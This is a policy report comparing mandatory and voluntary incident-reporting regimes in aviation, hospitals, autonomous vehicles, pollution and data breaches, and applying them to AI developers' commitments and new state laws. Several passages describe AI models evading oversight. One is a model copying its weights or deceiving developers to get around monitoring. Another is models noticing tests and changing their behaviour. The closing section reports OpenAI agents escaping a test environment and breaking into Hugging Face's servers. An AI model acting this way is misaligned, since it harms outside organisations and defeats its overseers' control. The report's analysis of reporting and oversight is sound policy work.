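Governments have imposed reporting duties in aviation, health care, road safety, pollution and data security, and the results depend heavily on what people must report and who can read the reports. Before the 2025 collision near Washington, airlines pooled their safety data in a scheme that the Army had never joined. A law can require everyone to take part, but people may still fail to notice an incident, not realise they have to report it, or leave out the worst part.

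### A duty to report, with protection, in European aviation

From 2003 a European directive required every member state to run a compulsory reporting system for aviation. According to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021), these systems missed information because staff feared the consequences of reporting, and because the directive did not require anyone to offer a voluntary channel for other hazards. Governments also withheld some data because they feared others would use it to compare safety records for marketing.

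The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) replaced the directive and has applied since November 2015. An airline captain who narrowly avoids another aircraft, for example, has 72 hours to report it to the airline, which then has up to 72 hours to notify the authorities. If the airline finds a safety risk, it must send the authorities a preliminary analysis within 30 days of the captain's report and normally a final one within three months. It must also correct the problem and check that the correction works, and the authorities can insist on further action.

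Every airline must also run a voluntary reporting system for hazards outside the compulsory list and for staff who have no duty to report. A flight attendant can choose whether to report a hazard, but if she reports one that may pose a safety risk, the airline must pass the report on.

The regulation protects people who report. Their employer may not penalise them for what they disclose, and national databases may not contain their names. Authorities may not bring proceedings over an inadvertent breach they know about only from a report, unless national criminal law requires otherwise. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or a severe disregard of an obvious risk. Someone who deliberately fails to report an event they had a duty to report can lose the protection and face a penalty. American pilots also get protection for reporting to NASA, but reporting is voluntary.

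The number of reports entering the central European database rose from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019, according to the European Commission's 2020 review of the regulation. The Commission concluded that the law had achieved its aim of producing more data, but air traffic also grew over those years. Most member states store compulsory and voluntary reports together, so the Commission could not tell how many of each they had received or how fully people had complied with the duty to report.

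Earlier figures show that such growth can be misleading. According to EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, the database received 6.6 reports a day in 2003 and 127 a day in 2007, after the directive took effect. Member states were still connecting their national databases to the European one, so the rise does not mean that pilots reported nineteen times as many incidents. The last state connected only around 2011. The size of the database is also uncertain, because EASA's and the Commission's totals for the end of 2014 differ by 18 per cent.

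Some national authorities told the Commission that collecting and processing reports left them little time for analysis. American officials had more data on close calls over the Potomac than they used. The Commission also found that colleagues in small organisations could guess from the circumstances who had reported an event, even with the name removed.

### Harm that hospital staff did not recognise

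In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government on health, recommended requiring hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries to their state, which would make information about these events public. Hospitals could report near misses and minor harm to confidential voluntary schemes. By 2008 about half the states had a compulsory system. A 2005 federal law also lets hospitals share reports with specialist safety organisations and generally prevents patients from using those reports in lawsuits.

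Measuring how much harm incident reporting systems miss requires a count that does not depend on reports. The inspector general of the US health department got one by having clinicians review the medical records of 780 patients. These were chosen at random from nearly a million patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65 (Roehr, 2012, *US hospital incident reporting systems do not capture most adverse events*). The reviewers estimated that 13.5 per cent of Medicare patients in hospital suffered an adverse event, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), and they also found many cases of temporary harm.

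The inspector general then asked the hospitals whether their own incident systems had recorded those events. All 189 had such a system, but the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* estimates that the systems captured only 14 per cent of the events. Administrators said that staff had not regarded 61 per cent as reportable. Staff would normally have reported the remaining 25 per cent but had not.

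Fear of punishment may explain some of this silence, but much of it came from staff not knowing what counted as an incident. If a patient developed an infection or reacted badly to a drug, a nurse might consider it a complication rather than an incident. Reporting also led to few changes. Hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 events that staff had reported and changed a policy after five of them (Levy 2012, *Tracking Adverse Events*).

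In July 2012 the inspector general published a follow-up that checked the harmful events against state law. About 60 per cent had happened in states with compulsory reporting, but only 12 per cent of all the events met those states' criteria for reporting. Hospitals had reported 1 per cent to the state, or roughly one in twelve of the events they were obliged to report. Most of the unreported ones had never entered the hospital's own system, so managers did not know about them and had little to conceal from the state.

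States also differ in what they require hospitals to report. Minnesota requires reports of a fixed list of serious events, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body, and publishes the numbers with each hospital's name. It receives several hundred reports a year. Pennsylvania also requires reports of near misses and keeps the reports confidential. It receives more than 250,000 a year, nearly all about events that harmed nobody, which shows that a government can collect many near-miss reports if it requires them and keeps them confidential. Pennsylvania has a little over twice Minnesota's population, so most of the difference must come from what the two states count, and the comparison cannot show whether naming hospitals discourages them from reporting.

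### What Cruise left out

Car crashes are easier to recognise than medical harm. In June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021). It covers self-driving cars and cars with driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake but need a human to supervise them. NHTSA served the order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The companies had to report serious crashes within a day of learning of them if the system had been in use in the 30 seconds before impact. A company that failed to report risked a fine of about $23,000 a day, up to about $115 million.

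The order gave NHTSA information that it previously got from news reports and complaints. In October 2024, for example, NHTSA opened an investigation of 2.4 million Teslas after receiving four reports of crashes in fog, sun glare or dust while the company's Full Self-Driving system was in use. One crash killed a pedestrian. If NHTSA had relied on complaints, it might have missed the pattern, because each driver knew about only one of the crashes.

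The reports are much less useful for comparing companies. In the first ten months, manufacturers reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance, and Tesla accounted for 273 of them. NHTSA warned against ranking companies by these figures. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, whereas other manufacturers often learned of a crash only if a customer complained. The figures were also not adjusted for how far each company's cars had driven. A duty to report known incidents therefore makes companies with better monitoring look more dangerous, which gives them a reason to monitor less.

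On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA on time, but did not mention the dragging in its written reports.

A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Staff planned to play the video without explaining it. A poor internet connection interrupted the video in some meetings, and staff did not describe the part that officials might have missed. The lawyers blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and did not find that staff had set out to deceive officials in those meetings. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted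 in a criminal settlement that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

Cruise paid about 2.1 million dollars in total: 1.5 million to NHTSA, 500,000 under the criminal settlement and 112,500 to a California regulator. General Motors had spent more than 10 billion on the company, so these fines could hardly have deterred it. California's motor vehicle department did far more damage when it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October 2023, partly because it believed the company had withheld footage. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. The company soon halted operations nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. The incomplete report was only part of the reason Cruise's robotaxi business ended, since the suspension also rested on doubts about the cars' safety and General Motors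 cited costs and competition.

As in aviation and nuclear power, a regulator could enforce the duty to report by withdrawing permission to operate. But regulators discovered Cruise's omission because a video existed and several agencies compared what the company had told them. If a company gave a false account of an incident on its own computers, there might be no similar evidence to expose it.

NHTSA has changed the order three times. The 2023 amendment gave companies five days to report less serious crashes and redefined when a system counts as "engaged" (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, which took effect in June 2025, extended the deadline for serious crashes to five days and stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes that were serious only because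 a vehicle had to be towed. NHTSA says the changes are meant to reduce the burden on companies and concentrate on critical information. Because of these changes, a fall in the number of reports after June 2025 would not show that the cars had become safer.

Some companies still report late. In August 2025 NHTSA began examining why Tesla had submitted reports of several crashes months after they happened. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

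### Publishing pollution without limiting it

Most incident reports go to an authority, but some laws require companies to tell the public. The emissions data that King and Lenox used to study chemical firms come from the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, two years after the Bhopal disaster. Factories that use more than a set amount of a listed chemical must estimate each year how much of it they release, and the government publishes the figures for each factory by name. The law sets no limit on releases, so a factory can report an enormous quantity and still comply.

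Publication still had effects. In 1988, before the first figures came out, the chemical company Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90 per cent. The economist James Hamilton found that publicly traded companies in the inventory lost an average of 4.1 million dollars in market value on the day of the first release in 1989. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found in 1997 that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Nationally, reported releases of the chemicals that were on the list for the whole period fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999.

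How much of that fall was real is disputed. Factories are allowed to estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and some reported a reduction only because they had changed their estimation method. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from government air monitors, and found that large reported drops did not always correspond to similar drops in the readings. For lead and nitric acid, the digits in the companies' figures also did not follow the usual pattern of real measurements, which suggests inaccurate reporting.

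The reporting threshold causes another distortion. Suppose a factory has to report once it uses 10,000 pounds of a solvent a year. It uses 10,100 pounds and releases half, so it reports releasing 5,050. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and releases 4,950. Its actual releases have fallen by 2 per cent, but it no longer has to report, so its recorded releases drop to zero. Lori Bennear estimated in 2008 that up to 40 per cent of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts might have come from factories dropping below the threshold.

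Even the real reductions may have had other causes. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and the government ran a voluntary programme to reduce 17 of the chemicals. The inventory began in every state at once, so researchers cannot compare states with and without it.

### Did breach laws reduce identity theft?

In 2003, California became the first US state to require companies to notify people whose personal data had leaked, and every other state eventually followed. Companies that have to report a breach may lose customers, so they have a reason to protect data better. Customers who are notified can also watch their bank accounts or change their passwords.

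States adopted breach disclosure laws at different times, and Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti used this variation to estimate the laws' effect in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (2011). Using identity theft complaints made to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, they compared changes in the rate in states that had just adopted a law with changes elsewhere. This removes the influence of lasting differences between states and of nationwide trends. The laws reduced identity theft by 6.1 per cent on average, according to the Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016).

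Romanosky and colleagues note that corporate breaches caused at most 35 per cent of the identity thefts whose origin was known. If that share held for all thefts and the laws affected only those caused by breaches, an overall fall of 6.1 per cent would mean a fall of at least 17 per cent in thefts caused by breaches.

The estimate is also fragile. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reported that an earlier draft, with data only up to 2007, put the reduction at about 2 per cent, and iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* quotes the draft's conclusion that the effect was not statistically significant. Complaints are an imperfect measure of theft. A letter about a breach may lead someone to report a theft they would otherwise never have noticed, making the law look less effective than it is. Companies that serve the whole country may also notify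 everyone once a few states require it, so people in states without a law benefit too. But some states adopted other protections at about the same time, such as a right to freeze one's credit file, and those could make the notification laws look more effective than they were.

The details of a law may matter more than its existence. In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari compared each state that adopted a law with a weighted combination of other states that had a similar trend beforehand. He found that the basic duty to tell consumers had little effect on reported identity theft, but laws that also required companies to notify a state regulator reduced it by about 10 per cent. Laws that made companies disclose even low-risk breaches were followed by an increase of about 4 per cent, perhaps because people who receive many warnings about minor breaches stop reading them. *Sound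 and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) still describes the laws' effectiveness as far from settled.

Kesari's results support sending reports to an expert body that can act on them and warning the public only when the risk is serious. The same approach would suit incidents that a company's customers can do little about.

### Duties without penalties, and one without a final rule

The International Health Regulations, one of Mengesha's main models for an AI registry, bind almost every country. A government must assess a suspicious outbreak within 48 hours and, if it might become an international emergency, notify the World Health Organization within another 24. The organisation can ask a government about an outbreak it has heard about from other sources, but it cannot fine a government that stays silent or inspect a country without its consent. Amendments that took effect in September 2025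 added a committee to encourage compliance but no penalties.

Governments that report promptly may suffer for it. In November 2021 South African scientists announced a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron, and within days many countries had banned travellers from southern Africa. The regulations are supposed to prevent unnecessary restrictions, but nobody can enforce that part either. A country that expects to lose its tourists and trade has a reason to wait for more evidence before notifying anyone. An AI developer that expected a report to stop only its own products would have a similar reason to wait.

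American companies that run essential services will soon have to report cyberattacks, but the requirement was not yet in force as of mid-November 2026. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022. Until then the government had relied mainly on voluntary cooperation, and the SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline attacks raised doubts about that approach, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Companies will have to report a substantial incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24. The act exempts their reports from public records requests and bars lawsuits based on them. If a company does not report, the government can subpoena the information and may pass it to prosecutors.

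None of this applies until the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues a detailed rule. It proposed one in April 2024 that would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Companies objected that the broad definition of an incident would flood the agency with trivial reports, and that many companies already report to other regulators. CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and two later targets. It sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still under way on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027, which would be nearly five years after the law passed.

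### Does compulsion produce better reports?

Compulsory reporting adds most when an event is easy to define and hard to overlook. An airbag deployment is unambiguous, and a manufacturer that receives data from its cars will know about it. Hospital staff had to judge whether a patient's bad outcome was an incident at all, and there the duty to report added very little. Some AI incidents, such as a model connecting to an outside server without permission, resemble an airbag deployment. Others, such as signs that a model is misleading its developers, would require the kind of judgement that hospital staff often did not make.

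Voluntary, confidential schemes are better at gathering reports of near misses and explanations of what went wrong. NASA's analysts can phone a pilot who wants to help and ask why a mistake happened, whereas a company that files a compulsory report may have its lawyers write no more than the form requires. But confidentiality may matter more here than whether reporting is voluntary. The law requires Pennsylvania's hospitals and Europe's airlines to report near misses, and it keeps those reports out of public view.

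Sharing reports widely has had mixed effects. Publicity gave polluters a reason to emit less, or at least to report less, and share prices reacted because investors could compare factories. In aviation, governments withheld data because they feared comparison, and nuclear inspectors wrote less candidly when the whole industry could read their evaluations. The effect probably depends on whether outsiders can check the report. They can put a monitor near a factory, but they usually rely on the people involved to explain how an accident almost happened. A reasonable design would therefore publish basic facts about serious incidents and keep the detailed accounts confidential.

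These are judgements from a handful of cases, and report counts aren't enough to confirm or refute them. Suppose an industry has 1,000 incidents a year and reports 10 per cent of them. A new law raises the share to 30 per cent, and companies learn enough to halve the number of incidents. The authority now receives 150 reports instead of 100, although the industry has become safer. If the law had instead made companies afraid to report, reports might have fallen while incidents increased.

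The effect of making reporting compulsory is hard to isolate. Legislators tend to require reporting after a disaster, when companies would have become more careful anyway, and voluntary schemes attract organisations that already take safety seriously. Differences between pilots and car manufacturers would also affect any comparison of NASA's voluntary system with NHTSA's compulsory order.

No well-known study has assigned similar organisations to compulsory and voluntary reporting and compared the results. The inspector general's hospital reviews come closest, because they checked two kinds of reporting system against the same independently identified events. The hospitals' internal systems captured 14 per cent of those events, and the compulsory state systems captured 1 per cent. The comparison is uneven, since the states asked only for the most serious events and many had no system. The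 hospitals' own systems were also not entirely voluntary, because Medicare requires hospitals to track harm. A fairer test would introduce compulsory reporting in some randomly chosen places before others, keep the definition of an incident fixed, and have reviewers search the records in both groups for unreported incidents.

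## What must AI developers disclose by law, and have they kept their voluntary promises?

AI developers promised to disclose a good deal before any law required it. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised to have people attack their models before release to find dangers, share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and publish what their models could and could not do. They also promised to let outsiders report flaws, label AI-generated content, study AI's harms to society, and apply AI to large social problems.

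Sixteen companies made a more demanding promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four joined them later. Each would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, stating the level of risk it considered intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risks below that level, it would not develop or deploy the model. Most leading Western developers had now committed in writing to hold back a model if its risks were too high. But each company set its own threshold and judged whether its own models had crossed it, and none faced a penalty for developing or deploying a model that had.

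According to Zhang and colleagues, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a similar document in December 2024. They promised to test their models before release and throughout their use. Five other companies signed an updated version in July 2025. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models' ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, but it has not published the results, so its competitors cannot learn from them.

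### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the 16 signatories on a rubric based on the eight commitments, using only what the companies had made public. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent. The average was just over 50 per cent. The six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon), each with at least 60 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

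A zero means that the scorers found no public evidence. A company may have good security but withhold the details so that thieves can't use them. Low scores still matter for coordination, because rivals can't rely on precautions they can't see. The scorers also had to interpret vague promises. For example, a company could claim that publishing a single paper fulfilled its promise to prioritise research on social harm.

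The study attributes part of the problem to the design of the commitments, which gave nobody the job of monitoring what companies did or reporting it to the public. More than two years later, public information still left it highly uncertain what the companies had done to keep their commitments. The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour. King and Lenox could compare chemical firms inside and outside Responsible Care, but nearly all the leading American AI developers signed in 2023, leaving few to compare them with, and some were already testing their models before they signed.

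### Frameworks and transparency since Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they required companies to publish a document by a set date. In December 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, all among the 20 signatories. Some were late. For example, xAI published a draft in February 2025 and said it would finish within three months, but took six.

Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best part of every framework would have scored only 52 per cent. Few companies quantified the risk they would accept or named a capability at which they would stop development. The scores cover only what the frameworks contain, so a company could score well and then ignore its own framework.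 But a framework that doesn't specify when the company would stop development is of little use to rivals that want to know this.

People can disagree about when a duty to publish applies, even if the duty itself is clear. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 as an "experimental" version and published a safety document about three weeks later. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them.

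Developers have also become less open by one measure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in the 2025 edition, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The researchers introduced new indicators that year and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the drop exaggerates how much individual companies changed.

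The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but have no reason to lead. Companies in general disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people used their models after release. A rival trying to judge whether a competitor was speeding up would most want to know about computing power. IBM gives away less by disclosing it because it doesn't compete to build the most capable models.

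### What the Frontier Model Forum's members tell each other

Anyone can read the published frameworks and scores, but the Forum's information-sharing agreement of March 2025 was meant to let developers warn each other privately. All the members signed it, agreeing to share information about flaws that let people get around a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and new capabilities that might cause large-scale harm.

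The Forum has not published the agreement's full text or the number of warnings, and it has announced no penalty for a member that withholds one. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a warning has ever led a developer to change its plans. Members are probably more willing to tell each other about flaws in safeguards than about new capabilities, because describing what an unreleased model can do reveals a developer's lead. A developer loses little by describing a trick for extracting weapons advice, and may get a similar warning in return. The agreement did not include xAI or any Chinese developer.

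### Three state laws and a European one

California was the first American state to turn some of these voluntary practices into legal duties. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, including its capability thresholds, its use of outside assessors and the risks from models that only its own staff use. It must also publish a report with each new model and, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use.

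New York followed with the RAISE Act, whose final text is the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The version the legislature first passed allowed penalties of up to 10 million dollars for a first offence and 30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the final version in March 2026. Its maximum penalties are a tenth as large. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' required frameworks identical, although New York's text also requires developers to describe their practices "in detail".

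The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have met the law's requirements for frameworks and reports, and to publish the auditor's findings with sensitive parts removed. A draft of SB 53 described by the California State Assembly would have required annual audits from 2030, but the final law does not. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard because the leading developers operate in all three states.

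The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Developers can use a code of practice published in July 2025 to show that they comply with the Act. Zhang and colleagues explain that the code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign it must show compliance another way. Signatories must define tiers of risk, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models might pass the highest tier. Most leading Western developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

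| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | European Union (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | As in California | As in California | Developers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ calculations |
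| What counts as an incident | Four "critical safety incidents" | The same four | The same four | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or violation of fundamental rights; the code adds serious security breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
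| Who gets the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and attorney general | The EU's AI Office and sometimes national authorities |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Must the developer follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | Signatories of the code commit to it |

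All three states require smaller frontier developers to report incidents too, but the penalties for failing to report apply only to large ones.

### What the states count as an incident

The three state laws define a critical safety incident in almost the same words. The definition covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if it results in death or injury. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than a billion dollars in damage. Loss of control over a model counts if it kills or injures someone. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

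Only this last definition clearly covers near misses, and it leaves a lot to the developer's judgement. Suppose a model copies its weights to an outside server, staff delete the copy an hour later, and nobody is hurt. If the model deceived nobody and used a connection that someone had left open, the developer would not have to report the event in any of the three states. If the model hid what it was doing, staff would still have to decide whether the episode materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The European code is clearer because it treats a model's copying of its own weights as a serious security breach, which a developer must report within five days.

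California's SB 53 failed to cover a real case in its first year. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said the attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, might have covered the attack. It would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been hurt.

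In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The proposal would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not the model in the example, because it did not break into anything.

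### A promise that the company writes and the state enforces

These laws lie between voluntary disclosure and a limit on what companies may do. The developer, not an official, decides which capabilities are too dangerous and what it must do about them. It then has to publish those decisions and has a legal duty to act on them. In the 1980s the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed something similar, "enforced self-regulation", in which companies would write their own rules and the state would punish violations. But his version required a regulator to approve the rules first, which the three American states don't require.

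Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release a model that can help build a biological weapon until it has blocked requests for such help. If it releases the model without the block, California's attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million. Falsely claiming that the block worked would also break the law, unless the developer made the claim in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. If the framework had never mentioned biological weapons, the developer might have failed to describe its thresholds adequately, but it would not have broken a promise about such weapons.

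The state therefore attaches penalties to some of what would otherwise be cheap talk. The ban on false statements covers a developer's claims about its current risks and safeguards, and the duty to follow its framework covers some of its plans. Rivals have somewhat more reason to believe both than they had in 2024. But the penalties are tiny compared with the stakes. The 27-billion-dollar fine that Gan's formulas implied for a one-month lead is 27,000 times California's maximum for one violation. Europe's maximum for a company with a turnover of 50 billion dollars would be 1.5 billion, which is still far too little by that measure.

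A lawsuit can hurt a company more than the penalty does, since the company may have to hand over internal documents and explain itself to customers and investors. But only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and New York and Illinois state that their laws give private parties no right to sue. A rival that slowed down because it trusted another company's framework has no claim under these laws if that company breaks it.

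A developer can also avoid a violation by changing its promise. All three states require it to publish a materially changed framework and its reasons within 30 days, but none requires advance notice or sets a minimum standard for the new version. The wording appears to allow a developer to weaken its framework, act on the change and tell the public four weeks later. Until then, its rivals would be relying on a promise that no longer existed. A state could prevent this by requiring developers to announce changes before they take effect.

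The law punishes companies only for breaking promises they have made, which also gives them a reason to keep those promises vague. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and conceded that the wording was ambiguous. A court would have had to decide what OpenAI had promised before deciding whether it had broken that promise. Companies can also leave ambitious promises out of the legally required document. Anthropic, for example, keeps that document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

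The Illinois audits could expose some of these evasions. The auditor must describe any material departure from the law's requirements, which include following the framework. It may also see documents that the public cannot. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can hire a different one next year, so an auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

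An audit of compliance also does not establish that the underlying tests are right. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour, and that even full access to weights and training logs does not solve this problem. A developer could therefore follow its framework exactly and honestly publish a result that its model had distorted.

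### Do the reports reach rival developers?

A developer's competitors will probably never read its incident reports. California's office may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. Illinois has a similar list of recipients, and New York's office may send them to other government bodies. All three laws exempt the reports from public records requests. None directs officials to warn other developers, whereas in aviation NASA's analysts warn whoever can correct a hazard.

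Each state will instead publish a yearly summary of anonymous, combined information about incidents. California must start in January 2027, New York in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. If a developer discovered an incident on 2 January 2027 and reported it on the last permitted day, 17 January, the summary covering it might not appear until a year later. In the TWA case, the same mistake recurred within six weeks. The summary may also have to be vague to keep the developer anonymous.

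Rivals learn more from what developers must publish. They can read each other's frameworks and, from 2028, the Illinois audits, which will give them yearly evidence of whether a competitor keeps its word. Because a statute requires each company to publish these documents, companies do not need an agreement that might violate competition law. But developers must publish model reports only when they deploy a model. Their summaries about models that only their own staff use go to the state in confidence, so governments learn about this hidden progress but rivals do not. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's analysis would need to see those models to shorten the detection lag.

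Governments could use the reports to coordinate developers without showing them to anyone else. An official who received similar reports from two companies could warn a third, or ask all of them to stop a certain kind of test. New York comes closest to planning for this. Its office may write rules that require more reporting or publication, and the law mentions "post-critical safety incident information, sharing plans and protocols" as possible subjects. The office could create part of Mengesha's registry by requiring developers to file plans for warning each other after an incident, though the law does not oblige it to.

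The state laws also give companies little reason to be frank. NASA's scheme shields pilots from punishment if they report promptly, but none of the three state laws does this for developers. Under the European code, a report at least does not count as an admission of wrongdoing. California does protect employees who handle critical safety incidents if they warn the attorney general or a federal authority about a serious danger. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous channel inside the company. Other employees have only the state's general whistleblower protections.

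### Enforcement so far

By mid-November 2026, no penalty under SB 53 was publicly known, and the laws in New York and Illinois had not yet taken effect. But on 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The reported claims, public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, do not depend on SB 53's definition of an incident.

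Bonta can therefore try to punish conduct that the state said OpenAI had no duty to report under SB 53. California's law on unfair business practices allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, but courts have some freedom in how they count violations and can order a company to change its practices. An order to stop testing dangerous models in poorly isolated environments would constrain OpenAI far more than SB 53's million-dollar penalty. The order would bind only OpenAI, though its rivals might take more care to avoid a similar suit.

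The case also shows how much information the state still lacks. Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September. His office says it does not know how large the problem is because the company has not answered its detailed questions about this and other incidents. OpenAI had publicly called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards. If the court treats such statements as evidence against the company, other developers may admit less after their own incidents.

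Two days after Bonta sued, California published recommendations for further legislation. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) lists among them safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. The standards would go beyond SB 53 because the state would decide at least part of what a developer has to do. Congress could still override all of the state laws, but Zhang and colleagues note that a December 2025 presidential order against state AI regulation generally cannot do so by itself.

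## Did disclosure lead AI developers to joint restraint in 2026?

After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic and Meta admitted that their models had also broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work, and company heads called for a slower pace. Transparency may have produced this restraint, but each company might have done the same out of alarm at its own models, regardless of what its rivals did.

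### Who noticed the incidents?

While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with some of their usual safeguards reduced, agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

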